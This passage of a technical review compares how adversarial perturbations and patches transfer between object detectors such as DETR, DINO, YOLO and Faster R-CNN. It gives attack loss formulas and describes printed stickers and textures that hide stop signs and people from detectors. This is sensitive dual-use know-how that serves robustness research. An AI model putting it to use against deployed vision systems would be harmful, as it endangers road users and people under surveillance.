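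### DETR does not behave like DINO

Winter and colleagues conclude in their abstract that modern attacks "show a significant lack of transferability to transformer-based architectures". The DINO results support this. DINO lost less than 5% of its mAP under CAA and EBAD. Under OSFD it lost between 15% and 40%, while most other detectors lost more than 70%.

Of the five detectors that CAA and EBAD never used as sources, DETR lost the most accuracy in all four columns of results. The version of EBAD that queried YOLOv3 reduced DETR from 80.3 mAP to about 37, whereas FCOS, with the same type of backbone, fell from 78.9 to about 48. Under OSFD, DETR lost between 89% and 94% of its accuracy, within four percentage points of FCOS each time. Even PhantomSponges, which is designed to overload NMS, reduced DETR's accuracy slightly more than YOLOv3's, although DETR has no NMS step.

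Winter and colleagues describe DETR as a standard transformer-based detector, so the conclusion in their abstract is too broad. Elsewhere in the paper they word it more narrowly, as a failure to reach "modern transformer-based architectures like DINO". That still rests on one detector, and "failure" is a strong word when OSFD perturbations made on Mask R-CNN cut DINO's mAP by 40%, from 89.6 to about 54.

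Purely convolutional detectors can also resist CAA and EBAD. YOLOX lost no more than about 12% to either attack, less than Mask R-CNN with its Swin backbone and far less than DETR. Winter and colleagues suggest that recent detectors look more robust partly because the benchmark never uses them as sources. But neither DINO nor DETR was a source, so the gap between them must have another explanation, possibly their different backbones and training.

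Results vary more between attacks on DETR than between DETR and FCOS under the same attack. OSFD caused far larger losses than EBAD with less visible changes. Winter and colleagues saw visible artefacts above an LPIPS of 0.3. EBAD at this setting scored 0.40, while OSFD scored 0.20 when made on YOLOv3 and 0.17 when made on Faster R-CNN. Raising CAA's perturbation budget ε from 10 to 30 increased DETR's loss from 24% to 55% and LPIPS from 0.13 to 0.31.

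The errors that transferred from YOLOv3 to DETR differed between EBAD and OSFD. The version of EBAD that queried YOLOv3 lowered DETR's mAP by 54%, but lowered DETR's localisation score, which ignores class labels, by only 20%. DETR still found most objects but mislabelled many of them, which is the error EBAD aims for. OSFD perturbations made on YOLOv3 lowered the localisation score by 94%.

These last figures come from the table with the duplicated rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN. The duplicated values appear to belong to FCOS, because they rank OSFD made on Mask R-CNN as the weakest of the three OSFD versions. That ranking matches FCOS's mAP losses but not Mask R-CNN's, since that version removed 99.4% of Mask R-CNN's mAP. The mAP table above is safer for comparing detectors.

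### Older attacks on DETR and DINO

Jayasundara and colleagues also list COCO results for DETR-R50 and DINO with a Swin-L backbone under attacks that compute the perturbation on a surrogate detector. They took these figures from the 2025 paper that introduced AFOG. The table shows them as relative drops from clean AP scores of 42.1 for DETR and 56.8 for DINO.

| Attack | Budget in pixel levels | Steps | DETR-R50 | DINO, Swin-L |
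|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARSDC | 13 | Over 3,000 | 86% | – |
| GHFD | 16 | 50 | 70% | 26% |
| GALD | 16 | 10 | 51% | – |
| RAP | 16 | 50 | 41% | 13% |
| RAD | 16 | 10 | 35% | 17% |
| UEA | 16 | 50 | 32% | 11% |
| DAG | 16 | 50 | 32% | 11% |

Even the weakest surrogate attack removed about a third of DETR-R50's AP, although Jayasundara and colleagues write that surrogate methods "leave DETR-R50 largely intact". GARSDC did much more damage, but it runs for thousands of steps and probably queries the target repeatedly, so it may not test transfer alone.

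They also describe the results as consistent with a finding they attribute to Nazeri and colleagues, that perturbations transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to the DETR family. The December 2024 preprint by Nazeri and colleagues does not contain this finding, because they made all their perturbations on DETRs. The transfer they call limited is from DETRs to convolutional detectors.

DAG's result suggests that attacks on region proposals can also affect a detector that doesn't use them. DAG reduced DETR's performance by 32% here. The drop was much smaller for the SSD and YOLOv3 models in Chow and colleagues' tests, probably because DAG's perturbations there were so small.

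DINO lost less accuracy than DETR under all five attacks that have figures for both, in line with Winter and colleagues' benchmark. But its losses to DAG, UEA and RAP, at 11% to 13%, are larger than any that CAA or EBAD caused in that benchmark. COCO's stricter accuracy score may be part of the reason.

DINO resists perturbations computed on other detectors, but it is vulnerable to attacks that use its own weights. One such attack, AFOG, cut DINO with Swin-L from 56.8 AP to 7.3 with half the perturbation budget of most attacks in the table. Random noise of the same size left it at 56.2.

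### Which direction is stronger?

Nazeri and colleagues made perturbations only on DETRs, and Winter and colleagues made them only on other designs, so neither study's results can be used to compare transfer in the two directions. Two other experiments allow this comparison. Li and colleagues' 2023 tests of LGP included two DETR-style detectors as both sources and targets. Chen and colleagues included Mask2Former with a Swin-T backbone in the driving-image experiment that compared Faster R-CNN with RetinaNet. Mask2Former is not strictly a detector, because it outlines objects instead of drawing boxes, but like DETR it predicts a set of objects from learned queries.

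The table gives the relative mAP drop of the target in each direction.

| Pair | Study | To the DETR-style model | From the DETR-style model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR | Li and colleagues | 57% | About 25% |
| TOOD and Deformable DETR | Li and colleagues | 60% | About 25% |
| Oriented R-CNN and AO2-DETR | Li and colleagues | 62% | 38% |
| S²A-Net and AO2-DETR | Li and colleagues | 56% | 39% |
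| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) and Mask2Former | Chen and colleagues | 55% | 18% |
| Faster R-CNN (Swin-T) and Mask2Former | Chen and colleagues | 66% | 30% |
| RetinaNet (ResNet-50) and Mask2Former | Chen and colleagues | 65% | 20% |
| RetinaNet (PVT) and Mask2Former | Chen and colleagues | 54% | 17% |

In all eight pairs, the DETR-style model was more vulnerable to the other detector's perturbations than the other detector was to its own. This is evidence against set-based detectors being generally resistant to perturbations from convolutional ones. Instead, DETR-style models seem to produce perturbations that transfer poorly.

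A weaker attack on the source model could explain some of this. PGD reduced Mask2Former's own mAP by 87%, compared with at least 95% for each of the six detectors in the experiment, and Deformable DETR kept more of its accuracy under LGP than Faster R-CNN or TOOD did. But the difference is probably too small to explain all of it. On the aerial images, LGP reduced AO2-DETR's mAP by 90% and Oriented R-CNN's by 95%, yet perturbations transferred much better from Oriented R-CNN to AO2-DETR than in reverse.

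The type of backbone does not fully explain Mask2Former's weakness as a source either. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone reduced the mAP of the five other detectors by 38% to 41%. Those from Mask2Former, also with a Swin-T, reduced the mAP of the same five by 17% to 20%. Mask2Former's training may have contributed, because its perturbations were more effective against four segmentation models with ResNet backbones, whose scores fell by 32% to 36%.

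These results are also hard to reconcile with the losses of nearly half that PGD attacks on DETRs caused in Faster R-CNN on KITTI. Li and colleagues used a penalty to limit visible change, whereas Nazeri and colleagues allowed every pixel to move by up to 10 levels, so the perturbations may not have been equally strong. The two studies also generated them from different DETR-style detectors. Running the same attack from DETR, Deformable DETR and DINO against one Faster R-CNN would show whether perturbations from some of them transfer better. For patches, *AdvSerial* found stronger transfer from a DETR-style detector to YOLO models than in the opposite direction.

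### Real-time DETR models

Whole-image transfer figures are hard to find for RT-DETR and RF-DETR, two newer DETR-style detectors built for real-time use. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) found RT-DETR noticeably more robust than YOLO and Faster R-CNN to a set of black-box attacks. But those attacks appear to have targeted each detector separately, so the result is little evidence of whether a perturbation made on a YOLO model would also work on RT-DETR. DETR and DINO gave such different results in the same benchmark that neither can be used to reliably predict how RT-DETR would perform.

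## Do adversarial patches show the same pattern?

Adversarial patches only partly show the same pattern. They also transfer unevenly, and the design families of the two detectors are a poor guide to how well a patch will transfer. Studies disagree most clearly about patches made on DETR-style detectors. The largest patch study found RT-DETR to be one of the worst detectors to make patches on, while a 2026 study got strong transfer from a Deformable DETR. Patches also raise a measurement problem that faint perturbations don't, because a patch hides part of the object even if its pattern has no effect.

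### Why a patch could transfer differently

An adversarial patch covers a limited area but can change the pixels there by any amount. A faint perturbation is usually made for a single photograph, whereas a patch usually has to work on many, so researchers train it on hundreds or thousands of images while resizing, rotating and relighting it at random. The pattern therefore can't depend on the details of one scene, and its large shapes should survive resizing that would blur a faint perturbation. Both properties should help the patch work on other detectors.

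A patch on someone's chest leaves the face, hands and legs visible, so a target detector that relies on those parts may still find the person. Wu, Lim and colleagues point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) that the patch also has to suppress every candidate box that overlaps the person.

A measured drop in detection performance combines the effect of the patch's pattern with the effect of covering the object. Only the pattern's effect indicates that two detectors share a weakness. Separating the two effects requires a control, such as a plain grey patch of the same size.

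### Printed signs and logos, 2018 to 2020

Several early studies tested printed objects in front of a camera. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, covered 20% to 25% of a stop sign with stickers and filmed it from up to 25 metres away. Stickers made to fool Faster R-CNN also hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7% of frames indoors and 76.8% outdoors. Stickers made to fool YOLOv3 transferred less well, and their success rates on other detectors were mostly above 50% indoors and below 20% outdoors.

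Zhao and colleagues also used YOLOv3 to design posters that make a detector report a stop sign where there is none. Outdoors, the posters fooled Mask R-CNN in 56.2% of frames, while the stickers for hiding a sign fooled it in 9%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes it hard to hide a real one and easy to pass off a fake.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Natural AE*, printed whole stop signs with perturbations meant to look like weathering. They generated two signs using a Faster R-CNN with an Inception v2 backbone and one using YOLOv2, then photographed each from 45 positions indoors and 45 outdoors. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, indoors then outdoors, with results on the source detector in bold.

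| Target | First Faster R-CNN sign | Second Faster R-CNN sign | YOLOv2 sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception v2 | **73 / 60** | **58 / 80** | 2 / 0 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 16 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 9 |
| YOLOv2 | 4 / 7 | 0 / 4 | **71 / 82** |
| SSD, Inception v2 | 33 / 31 | 20 / 13 | 36 / 38 |
| SSD, MobileNet v2 | 51 / 44 | 58 / 31 | 78 / 56 |

The signs made on one Faster R-CNN rarely fooled the other, but often fooled the SSDs. A shared backbone doesn't explain this, because the SSD with MobileNet was more vulnerable than the one with Inception v2. Xue and colleagues attribute the SSDs' vulnerability to their extra feature layers, but didn't test this.

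A simpler possibility is that the SSDs were worse at recognising even unaltered stop signs. Xue and colleagues report that an unaltered sign never fooled the two source detectors, but they did not include the SSDs in that control. Their formula for these rates counts only positions from which the target recognises the unaltered sign. Yet every rate is a whole number of photographs out of 45, so either the SSDs recognised the unaltered sign every time or the researchers did not exclude the positions where they failed to.

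A detector that misses many signs should also be hard to trick into seeing false ones. Zhao and colleagues' fake stop signs fooled SSD in 8.4% of outdoor frames, compared with about half for the three two-stage detectors. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) generated company-style logos that detectors mistake for traffic signs. Logos made on one of two Faster R-CNNs fooled the other in 51% or 64% of cases, depending on which one they were made on, but fooled an SSD in only 17% or 28%. That SSD had a clean mAP of 61.64, while both Faster R-CNNs scored above 90.

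Logos made on the SSD fooled the two Faster R-CNNs in 21% and 39% of cases. These figures are less certain because the method produced a working logo for SSD in only 5% of attempts, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of 28 logos. Kotuliak and colleagues attribute the stronger transfer between the Faster R-CNNs to their shared architecture, but SSD's lower accuracy could explain some of the gap.

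### How much of the damage is just covering the person?

Wu and colleagues tested patches on people more systematically. They trained each patch on 10,000 COCO images to lower the scores of all of a detector's candidate boxes, then placed it over every person in the test images. Their main source detectors were YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two Faster R-CNNs with ResNet-50 backbones. One Faster R-CNN, C4, uses features at a single resolution, and the other, FPN, uses a feature pyramid.

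The table gives average precision (AP) for the person class. The brackets show the percentage by which AP was lower with the adversarial patch than with a plain grey patch. The last column is for a YOLOv3 that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN, C4 | Faster R-CNN, FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 | 74.5 |
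| Grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 | 57.5 |
| Made on C4 | **24.5** (47) | 31.4 (37) | 37.9 (21) | 57.6 (12) | 48.3 (16) |
| Made on FPN | 20.9 (54) | **23.5** (53) | 22.6 (53) | 40.2 (39) | 40.3 (30) |
| Made on YOLOv2 | 21.1 (54) | 21.5 (57) | **10.7** (78) | 18.1 (72) | 25.7 (55) |
| Made on YOLOv3 | 28.3 (38) | 31.5 (37) | 20.0 (58) | **17.8** (73) | 36.1 (37) |

The Faster R-CNNs lost about 40% of their AP to the grey patch alone, while YOLOv2 lost only 25% and YOLOv3 only 20%. Without this control, patches would seem to transfer to Faster R-CNN better than they do.

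Wu and colleagues conclude that YOLO patches transfer well to Faster R-CNN, while Faster R-CNN patches are not very effective against YOLO. This holds for the C4 model after allowing for the grey patch's effect, but not clearly for FPN. The FPN patch removed 53% of YOLOv2's remaining AP and 39% of YOLOv3's. The YOLOv3 patch removed 37% to 38% of the two Faster R-CNNs' remaining AP, and the YOLOv2 patch removed 54% to 57%. The source model seems to matter more than its detector family.

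The patch trained on YOLOv2 even did slightly more damage to both Faster R-CNNs than the patches trained on those detectors. Image size may partly explain this. When training patches on Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues shrank images to 250 pixels on the shorter side, which they found worked better, but they tested at 800. For YOLO, they used 640 pixels in both training and testing. The Faster R-CNN patches were therefore tested at a very different scale from the one used in training, even on their own source detector.

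The retrained YOLOv3 is a useful check on cross-family results because it has different weights but the same architecture. The YOLOv3 patch removed 73% of the remaining AP from the original model, but only 37% from either the retrained one or the Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid (FPN). Changing the weights therefore weakened this patch about as much as changing the architecture did. Retraining did not weaken the FPN patch, which left a retrained copy of its source with lower AP than the original (19.6 against 23.5).

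Training a patch on detectors from both families did not always help either. YOLOv3 scored 39.0 AP against a patch trained on both YOLOv2 and the FPN model, compared with 18.1 against the patch trained on YOLOv2 alone. Adding the FPN model hardly changed the results on the two Faster R-CNNs.

Wu and colleagues then printed the patches as posters and took 630 photographs at 15 locations. The anchor-free FCOS was the most vulnerable detector, even though they had trained no patch on an anchor-free model, and the FPN model was the most robust. They suggest that a poster might disturb FCOS by covering the centre of the person, but ordinary posters that covered people in the same way did not fool it. FCOS was quite robust when they printed the patterns on clothing instead, so the ranking of detectors can depend on how the attacker displays the pattern.

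### Twenty-eight real-time detectors

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of newer models in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*. They made ten patches with each of 28 detectors trained on COCO, then tested all 280 patches on every detector. Apart from RT-DETR models, the detectors were all YOLOs, namely versions 7 to 10 and YOLO-NAS, a design found by automated search.

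The researchers trained the patches on INRIA, a dataset of pedestrian photographs, to lower the detector's highest score. In the tests, each patch was a square centred on the person, with sides three-quarters as long as the shorter side of the person's box. In a box 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, the patch covers just over a fifth of the area. They present the results as heat maps of the mAP drop, so the comparisons below use the rank of the drops, not their exact size.

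Within an architecture, patches made on larger models usually transferred better, though there were exceptions, including the large YOLOv7-E6E. The best sources were the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models. Pham and colleagues also found that whole-image perturbations transferred better when made on larger YOLOv8 models, but their attack changed images more when the source was larger, which could explain the better transfer. That explanation is less likely for the patches, because they all covered the same area.

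Patches from RT-DETR transferred far less well than those from YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, but so did patches from YOLO-NAS and the two smallest YOLOv8 models. Detectors without a DETR-style design can therefore also be poor sources, although the design may contribute to RT-DETR's poor transfer.

RT-DETR patches did less damage than patches from most of the YOLO groups, even on RT-DETR models. If these patches barely work on the architecture that produced them, they may transfer weakly because they are poor patches to begin with. Bayer and colleagues used the same loss for RT-DETR as for YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and YOLO-NAS, and it may suit some detectors better than others.

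RT-DETR resisted patches made on YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 relatively well. But Bayer and colleagues rate YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 as the most robust overall, so robustness does not distinguish RT-DETR from the YOLO models. The results were similar on COCO, though the drops were larger. Patches of random noise also did more damage on COCO, so some of the increase was not due to the patches' training.

### A texture that covers most of the body

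*AdvSerial* (July 2026) used a texture covering about 85% of a person's body instead of a patch on the chest, and trained it on figures rendered in many poses and from many angles. It trained a separate texture on each of YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, then tested each texture on the other detectors.

| Source | Target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
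| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81–29.90% |
| YOLO models | Deformable DETR | 16.19–61.90% |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO models | 74.10–74.67% |

Patches transfer far better from Deformable DETR to the YOLO models than in the other direction. This reverses the pattern in Li and colleagues' whole-image tests, where Deformable DETR was the weakest source. It also contrasts with RT-DETR's poor performance in Bayer and colleagues' study.

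The two patch studies used different DETR-style detectors. The AdvSerial texture also covers much more of the person than Bayer and colleagues' patches, and it was trained for 1,500 epochs rather than 100. Any of these differences could affect the results. Training length could explain part of the disagreement if good patches against DETR-style detectors take longer to optimise. Training RT-DETR patches for longer would test this.

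The Faster R-CNN figures need more caution. In a separate comparison of attacks, plain white, grey and random-noise clothing counted as a successful attack on Faster R-CNN in 5.5% to 6.3% of cases, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The lowest figure in the matrix, 3.81%, is therefore no better than the rate for non-adversarial clothing.

In that same comparison, a texture made on YOLOv2 has a success rate of 79.24% on Faster R-CNN. In the matrix, no texture made on a YOLO model exceeds 29.90% on Faster R-CNN. The two figures can't both describe the same texture under the same conditions. If the higher one is right, transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN is nearly as strong as transfer from YOLOv5 to YOLOv2, and most of the supposed barrier between families disappears. The matrix results are closer to those of seven earlier attacks in the comparison, which scored between 20% and 30% on Faster R-CNN.

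AdvSerial also tested textures made on YOLOv2 against the smallest versions of three newer YOLO models. The table gives recall (the share of people the detector still found) for these textures and for two earlier attacks.

| Attack | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatPatch | 98.29% | 96.97% | 98.29% |
| AdvReal | 82.86% | 85.88% | 92.57% |
| AdvSerial | 63.81% | 67.05% | 92.38% |

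The texture made YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n miss about a third of the people, but YOLOv12n missed fewer than 8%. AdvSerial was practically no better than AdvReal on YOLOv12n, although it was much better on the other two. An attack therefore won't necessarily transfer between two detectors just because both are YOLO models. YOLOv10n works without NMS, but its recall was only about three points higher than YOLOv8n's, which suggests that removing NMS gave it little protection.

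### Do "family-specific inductive biases" explain the matrix?

AdvSerial argues that patches mainly exploit "family-specific inductive biases", meaning tendencies in what a detector learns that come from its design. It attributes both the weak transfer between families and the difference between directions to mismatched detection heads and training objectives. No experiment in the paper isolates either cause.

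The strong transfer from Deformable DETR is hard to reconcile with this account. A texture that exploited biases peculiar to DETR-style detectors should fail on YOLO models, but this one succeeded about three-quarters of the time. The mismatch between the two heads is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the asymmetry on its own. The YOLOv12n result is also a problem for this account, because a texture made on one YOLO model barely affected another.

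Differences in backbone are a competing explanation. The YOLO models in the matrix have Darknet-type backbones, while Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR both have a ResNet-50, so switching from YOLO to either of the others changes the backbone as well as the head. YOLOv12n's backbone also differs from YOLOv2's in being built around attention. All the detectors were trained on COCO, so the matrix can't show how much overlapping training data contributes to transfer.

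Model size could matter too. AdvSerial reports that Deformable DETR needs about 78 billion operations per image, compared with fewer than 8 billion for YOLOv2 and the small YOLOv5. Bayer and colleagues found that larger models usually make better patches, so we would expect patches to transfer better from Deformable DETR to these two models than in the other direction. We would not expect strong transfer to YOLOv3 on this basis, because it needs about 140 billion operations.

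A direct test of AdvSerial's explanation would put a YOLO-style head and a DETR-style head on the same backbone, train both detectors on the same images, and test each one's patches on the other. It would also need a second copy of each detector, trained from different starting weights, to measure how well patches transfer between detectors of the same design. Even with the architecture unchanged, a patch can lose half of its effect beyond what plain covering causes, as Wu and colleagues found with a retrained YOLOv3.

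## Do region proposals or dense anchor heads explain resistance?

Neither region proposals nor dense anchor heads explain the large differences in transfer. When Faster R-CNN and a one-stage detector have the same backbone and similar training, perturbations made on a third model usually do less damage to Faster R-CNN, but by less than five percentage points. Anchor-free detectors have no consistent advantage over anchor-based ones.

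### What each idea predicts

The argument from region proposals combines two claims, and the argument from anchors adds another. Each makes a prediction that can fail:

- **Re-pooling protects the target.** Faster R-CNN's second stage pools and classifies each region afresh, which might disrupt a perturbation tuned to a dense one-stage head. If so, such a perturbation should do clearly less damage to Faster R-CNN than to a one-stage detector with the same backbone.
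- **Attacks on proposals need proposals.** A perturbation tuned to an RPN might find nothing to act on in SSD or YOLO. If so, it should work on other detectors with an RPN and fail on those without one.
- **Anchor layouts have to match.** A perturbation might exploit the sizes, shapes and positions of the source's anchors. If so, it should transfer best to detectors with the same anchors and worst to those with none.

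### The region-pooling conjecture

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) suggested that region pooling might break up adversarial patterns. They also pointed out that a detector has to find its own box and can't place it very accurately, so the classifier never receives exactly the crop an attacker planned for.

To build an attack that worked from many viewpoints, they filmed stop signs from an approaching camera and placed the same texture on the sign in every training frame. They then adjusted the texture to lower Faster R-CNN's highest stop-sign score in each frame, averaged across frames. Each step changed the texture by one brightness level, and the process took hundreds or thousands of steps.

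They then ran YOLO 9000, a one-stage detector, on the altered frames. The table totals their results for three perturbed signs across all distances and all training, validation and test frames.

| Background | Altered frames | Faster R-CNN still found the sign | YOLO 9000 still found the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 104 | 8 (8%) | 47 (45%) |
| Sky | 156 | 4 (3%) | 138 (88%) |

YOLO missed about half of these signs against trees but only 12% against the sky, so Lu and colleagues' claim that the signs fool it about half the time does not hold for both backgrounds. They give no results for YOLO on the unaltered signs, so it may have missed some of the signs even without the alterations.

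Small perturbations made for a single image never fooled YOLO. Halving the image's resolution and then restoring it also stopped them from fooling Faster R-CNN, which then detected the sign in all ten test images. The same treatment barely affected the large patterns. The small perturbations may therefore have failed on YOLO simply because they were fragile.

This experiment can't test the conjecture, because the source had region pooling and the target did not. It does show that pooling doesn't stop an attacker who can compute gradients through it. Lu and colleagues concluded that box prediction acts as "a form of natural defense" because they needed such large patterns. However, those patterns also had to work across different distances, angles and lighting, which would probably require large patterns even without region pooling.

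### RAP attacks the proposals directly

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) introduced RAP in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*. They reasoned that because many detectors rely on a few standard RPNs, an attacker who disables the RPN does not need to know the rest of the detector.

RAP first selects the proposals worth attacking. It sets $z_j = 1$ if proposal $j$ has a score above 0.4 and an IoU above 0.1 with a true object, and $z_j = 0$ otherwise. It then adds two losses and changes the image to minimise their sum:

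$$L_{\text{label}} = \sum_j z_j \log s_j$$

$$L_{\text{shape}} = \sum_j z_j \big[(\Delta x_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta y_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta w_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta h_j - \tau)^2\big]$$

The label loss lowers each selected proposal's objectness score $s_j$, which is the RPN's confidence that the box contains an object. The shape loss pushes the four predicted box adjustments towards a very large value, $\tau = 100{,}000$, so that any proposal that survives has the wrong position and size.

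The gradient of RAP's shape loss with respect to each box adjustment is about 200,000 in magnitude, while the gradient of its label loss with respect to the RPN's raw score is less than 1. If the code adds the losses as the paper writes them, RAP is mostly an attack on box shape.

At each step, RAP scales the gradient to a fixed length and subtracts it from the image. It stops after 210 steps, or earlier if no selected proposals remain or the image quality falls below a set limit.

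Li and colleagues tested RAP on 3,000 COCO images with five Faster R-CNNs, whose backbones were VGG16, MobileNet and three sizes of ResNet. RAP reduced the source detector's mAP by 73% to 91%, but reduced the other Faster R-CNNs' mAP by only 4% to 26%. It reduced the mAP of R-FCN, which also has an RPN, by 4% to 13%. Even the five perturbations combined reduced R-FCN's mAP by only 22%.

Every target in this experiment had an RPN, so a missing RPN can't be why RAP transferred poorly. The results also count against the anchor explanation. The Faster R-CNNs came from one implementation, and RAP directly attacked their anchors' scores and adjustments, yet most of the damage did not transfer to a new backbone.

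### TransRPN replaces the outputs with features

Three years later, part of the same group (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021) argued in *TransRPN* that an RPN resembles SSD and YOLO because all three predict boxes in one pass over a feature map. An attack on the RPN might therefore transfer to detectors without one, if it did not overfit to the RPN's outputs.

They compared three losses. The confidence loss is RAP's label loss with a stricter rule for choosing proposals. The shape loss moves the predicted adjustments away from their correct values. The feature loss, which TransRPN uses, ignores proposals and compares the feature maps of the original image, $f_i$, with those of the perturbed image, $f'_i$:

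$$L_f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{f_i^{\top} f'_i}{\|f_i\|\,\|f'_i\|}$$

Each term is the cosine similarity of two maps, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. TransRPN minimises the average over $k = 3$ maps, using up to 20 signed-gradient steps with a budget of 15 levels. Each step also includes part of the previous gradients.

The table shows relative mAP drops in percent, converted from results on 1,000 COCO images. Bold marks the Faster R-CNN that contains the attacked RPN. Both YOLO models have a MobileNet backbone.

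| Attacked RPN and loss | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, VGG16 | SSD, ResNet-50 | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| VGG16, confidence | **96** | 38 | 17 | 7 | 14 | 15 |
| VGG16, shape | **96** | 62 | 29 | 14 | 30 | 33 |
| VGG16, feature | **100** | 97 | 85 | 62 | 89 | 88 |
| ResNet-50, confidence | 15 | **91** | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
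| ResNet-50, shape | 19 | **98** | 10 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| ResNet-50, feature | 87 | **100** | 49 | 26 | 57 | 58 |

Perturbations made with the confidence loss on the ResNet-50 RPN did no more damage to the SSD and YOLO models than random noise. This is the best evidence that attacks on region proposals work only against detectors that use them. But the same perturbations reduced the VGG16 Faster R-CNN's mAP by only 15%, even though that detector has an RPN. Li and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to overfitting to the RPN architecture. Since the losses also transfer poorly between RPNs, overfitting to one particular trained network seems a better description.

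The feature loss changed the outcome on every target. With the VGG16 RPN, it increased YOLOv3's drop in mAP from 15% to 88%. Adding the confidence loss to the feature loss weakened the attack, leaving YOLOv3 with 0.15 mAP instead of 0.05. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra loss diverts part of the gradient.

Despite its name, TransRPN mainly attacks backbone features. The three VGG16 maps it uses come from the third, fourth and fifth convolutional blocks, and the last of these feeds the second stage as well as the RPN. The loss contains no anchors, scores or proposals. TransRPN's success therefore shows that an attack on a Faster R-CNN's backbone features can transfer to one-stage detectors, but not that RPNs and SSD heads share a weakness.

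The source model does not need a detection head. Li and colleagues also ran DR, an attack that computes perturbations on an image classifier. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, it reduced the mAP of both YOLO models by 67% and that of the SSDs by 58% to 65%.

### The case for some effect of the head

TransRPN's perturbations still reduced mAP less on SSD than on Faster R-CNN when both targets had the same type of backbone. With ResNet-50 targets, perturbations from the VGG16 RPN removed 97% of Faster R-CNN's mAP but only 62% of SSD's. With VGG16 targets, perturbations from the ResNet-50 RPN removed 87% and 49%, respectively. Something about the SSDs other than their backbone type must therefore matter.

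Image size is one possible explanation, since SSD shrinks most photographs. In the test with 224-pixel images, which no standard SSD has to shrink, the VGG16 perturbations cut the score of the Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 by 93% and that of the matching SSD by 79%. The gap narrowed from 35 points to 14, though the detectors' clean scores were also much lower at this size.

The perturbations made on a classifier reversed the order. DR reduced the mAP of the VGG16 Faster R-CNN by 45% and that of the VGG16 SSD by 65%. The ResNet-50 versions lost 39% and 58%. We would expect this if re-pooling protected Faster R-CNN, but Faster R-CNN had no such protection when the perturbations came from another Faster R-CNN's backbone. Perhaps the Faster R-CNNs had learned similar features through similar training, and the perturbations exploited that similarity. SSD and Faster R-CNN differ in too many ways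 for these results to settle the question.

### Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on the same backbone

The driving-image experiment by Chen and colleagues is a better test. It uses a Faster R-CNN and a RetinaNet on each of two ResNets, all trained on the same dataset. Perturbations made on a third model are the most useful, because neither target then has the advantage or disadvantage of being the source. The table gives relative mAP drops in percent for perturbations made on five segmentation models.

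| Source | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | RetinaNet, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 71 | 75 | 52 | 52 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 70 | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| GCNet, ResNet-50 | 71 | 76 | 53 | 54 |
| GCNet, ResNet-101 | 67 | 69 | 73 | 76 |
| Mask2Former, Swin-T | 18 | 20 | 17 | 17 |

There are 18 such comparisons, including those with perturbations made on other detectors. RetinaNet lost the larger share of its mAP in 14 of them, but by less than five percentage points each time. Changing the source of the perturbation changed the losses by up to about 70 points.

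The re-pooling claim is about perturbations made on dense heads, and the gap was just as small when they were made on the RetinaNet with a PVT backbone. Both ResNet-50 targets lost a little over 60%, a drop large enough for a protective effect to be visible.

Pham and colleagues, whose Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet also share a backbone type, found the same pattern on COCO. RetinaNet lost 2 to 4 points more than Faster R-CNN against perturbations from each of five YOLOv8 models and a Swin-T detector. A second stage may therefore provide a little protection, but it can't explain why Faster R-CNN lost 18% in one study and 99% in another.

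The driving-image experiment used a large perturbation budget of 16 levels, and a head effect might be bigger at smaller budgets. Chen and colleagues varied the budget only for pairs of a detector and a segmentation model. For perturbations made on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, the loss in the matching Mask R-CNN fell from 92% at 16 levels to 69% at 8 and 32% at 4. Both models use region proposals, so the figures can't show whether re-pooling helps at these budgets.

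### Do anchors have to match?

Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet both use anchors, but their standard versions place different numbers of anchors at each position. In the driving-image experiment, perturbations still transferred very well between the two detectors when both had the same ResNet, so transfer does not require identical anchor layouts. RAP's results show that similar anchors do not guarantee transfer either.

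Anchor-free targets are a harder test. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) introduced EBAD in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* and measured how its success changed as they added source detectors one at a time. Their targets included RetinaNet and FreeAnchor (one-stage with anchors), Libra R-CNN (two-stage with anchors) and FoveaBox (anchor-free). The table gives the success rate for mislabelling, in percent, on 500 VOC images with a perturbation budget of 10 levels.

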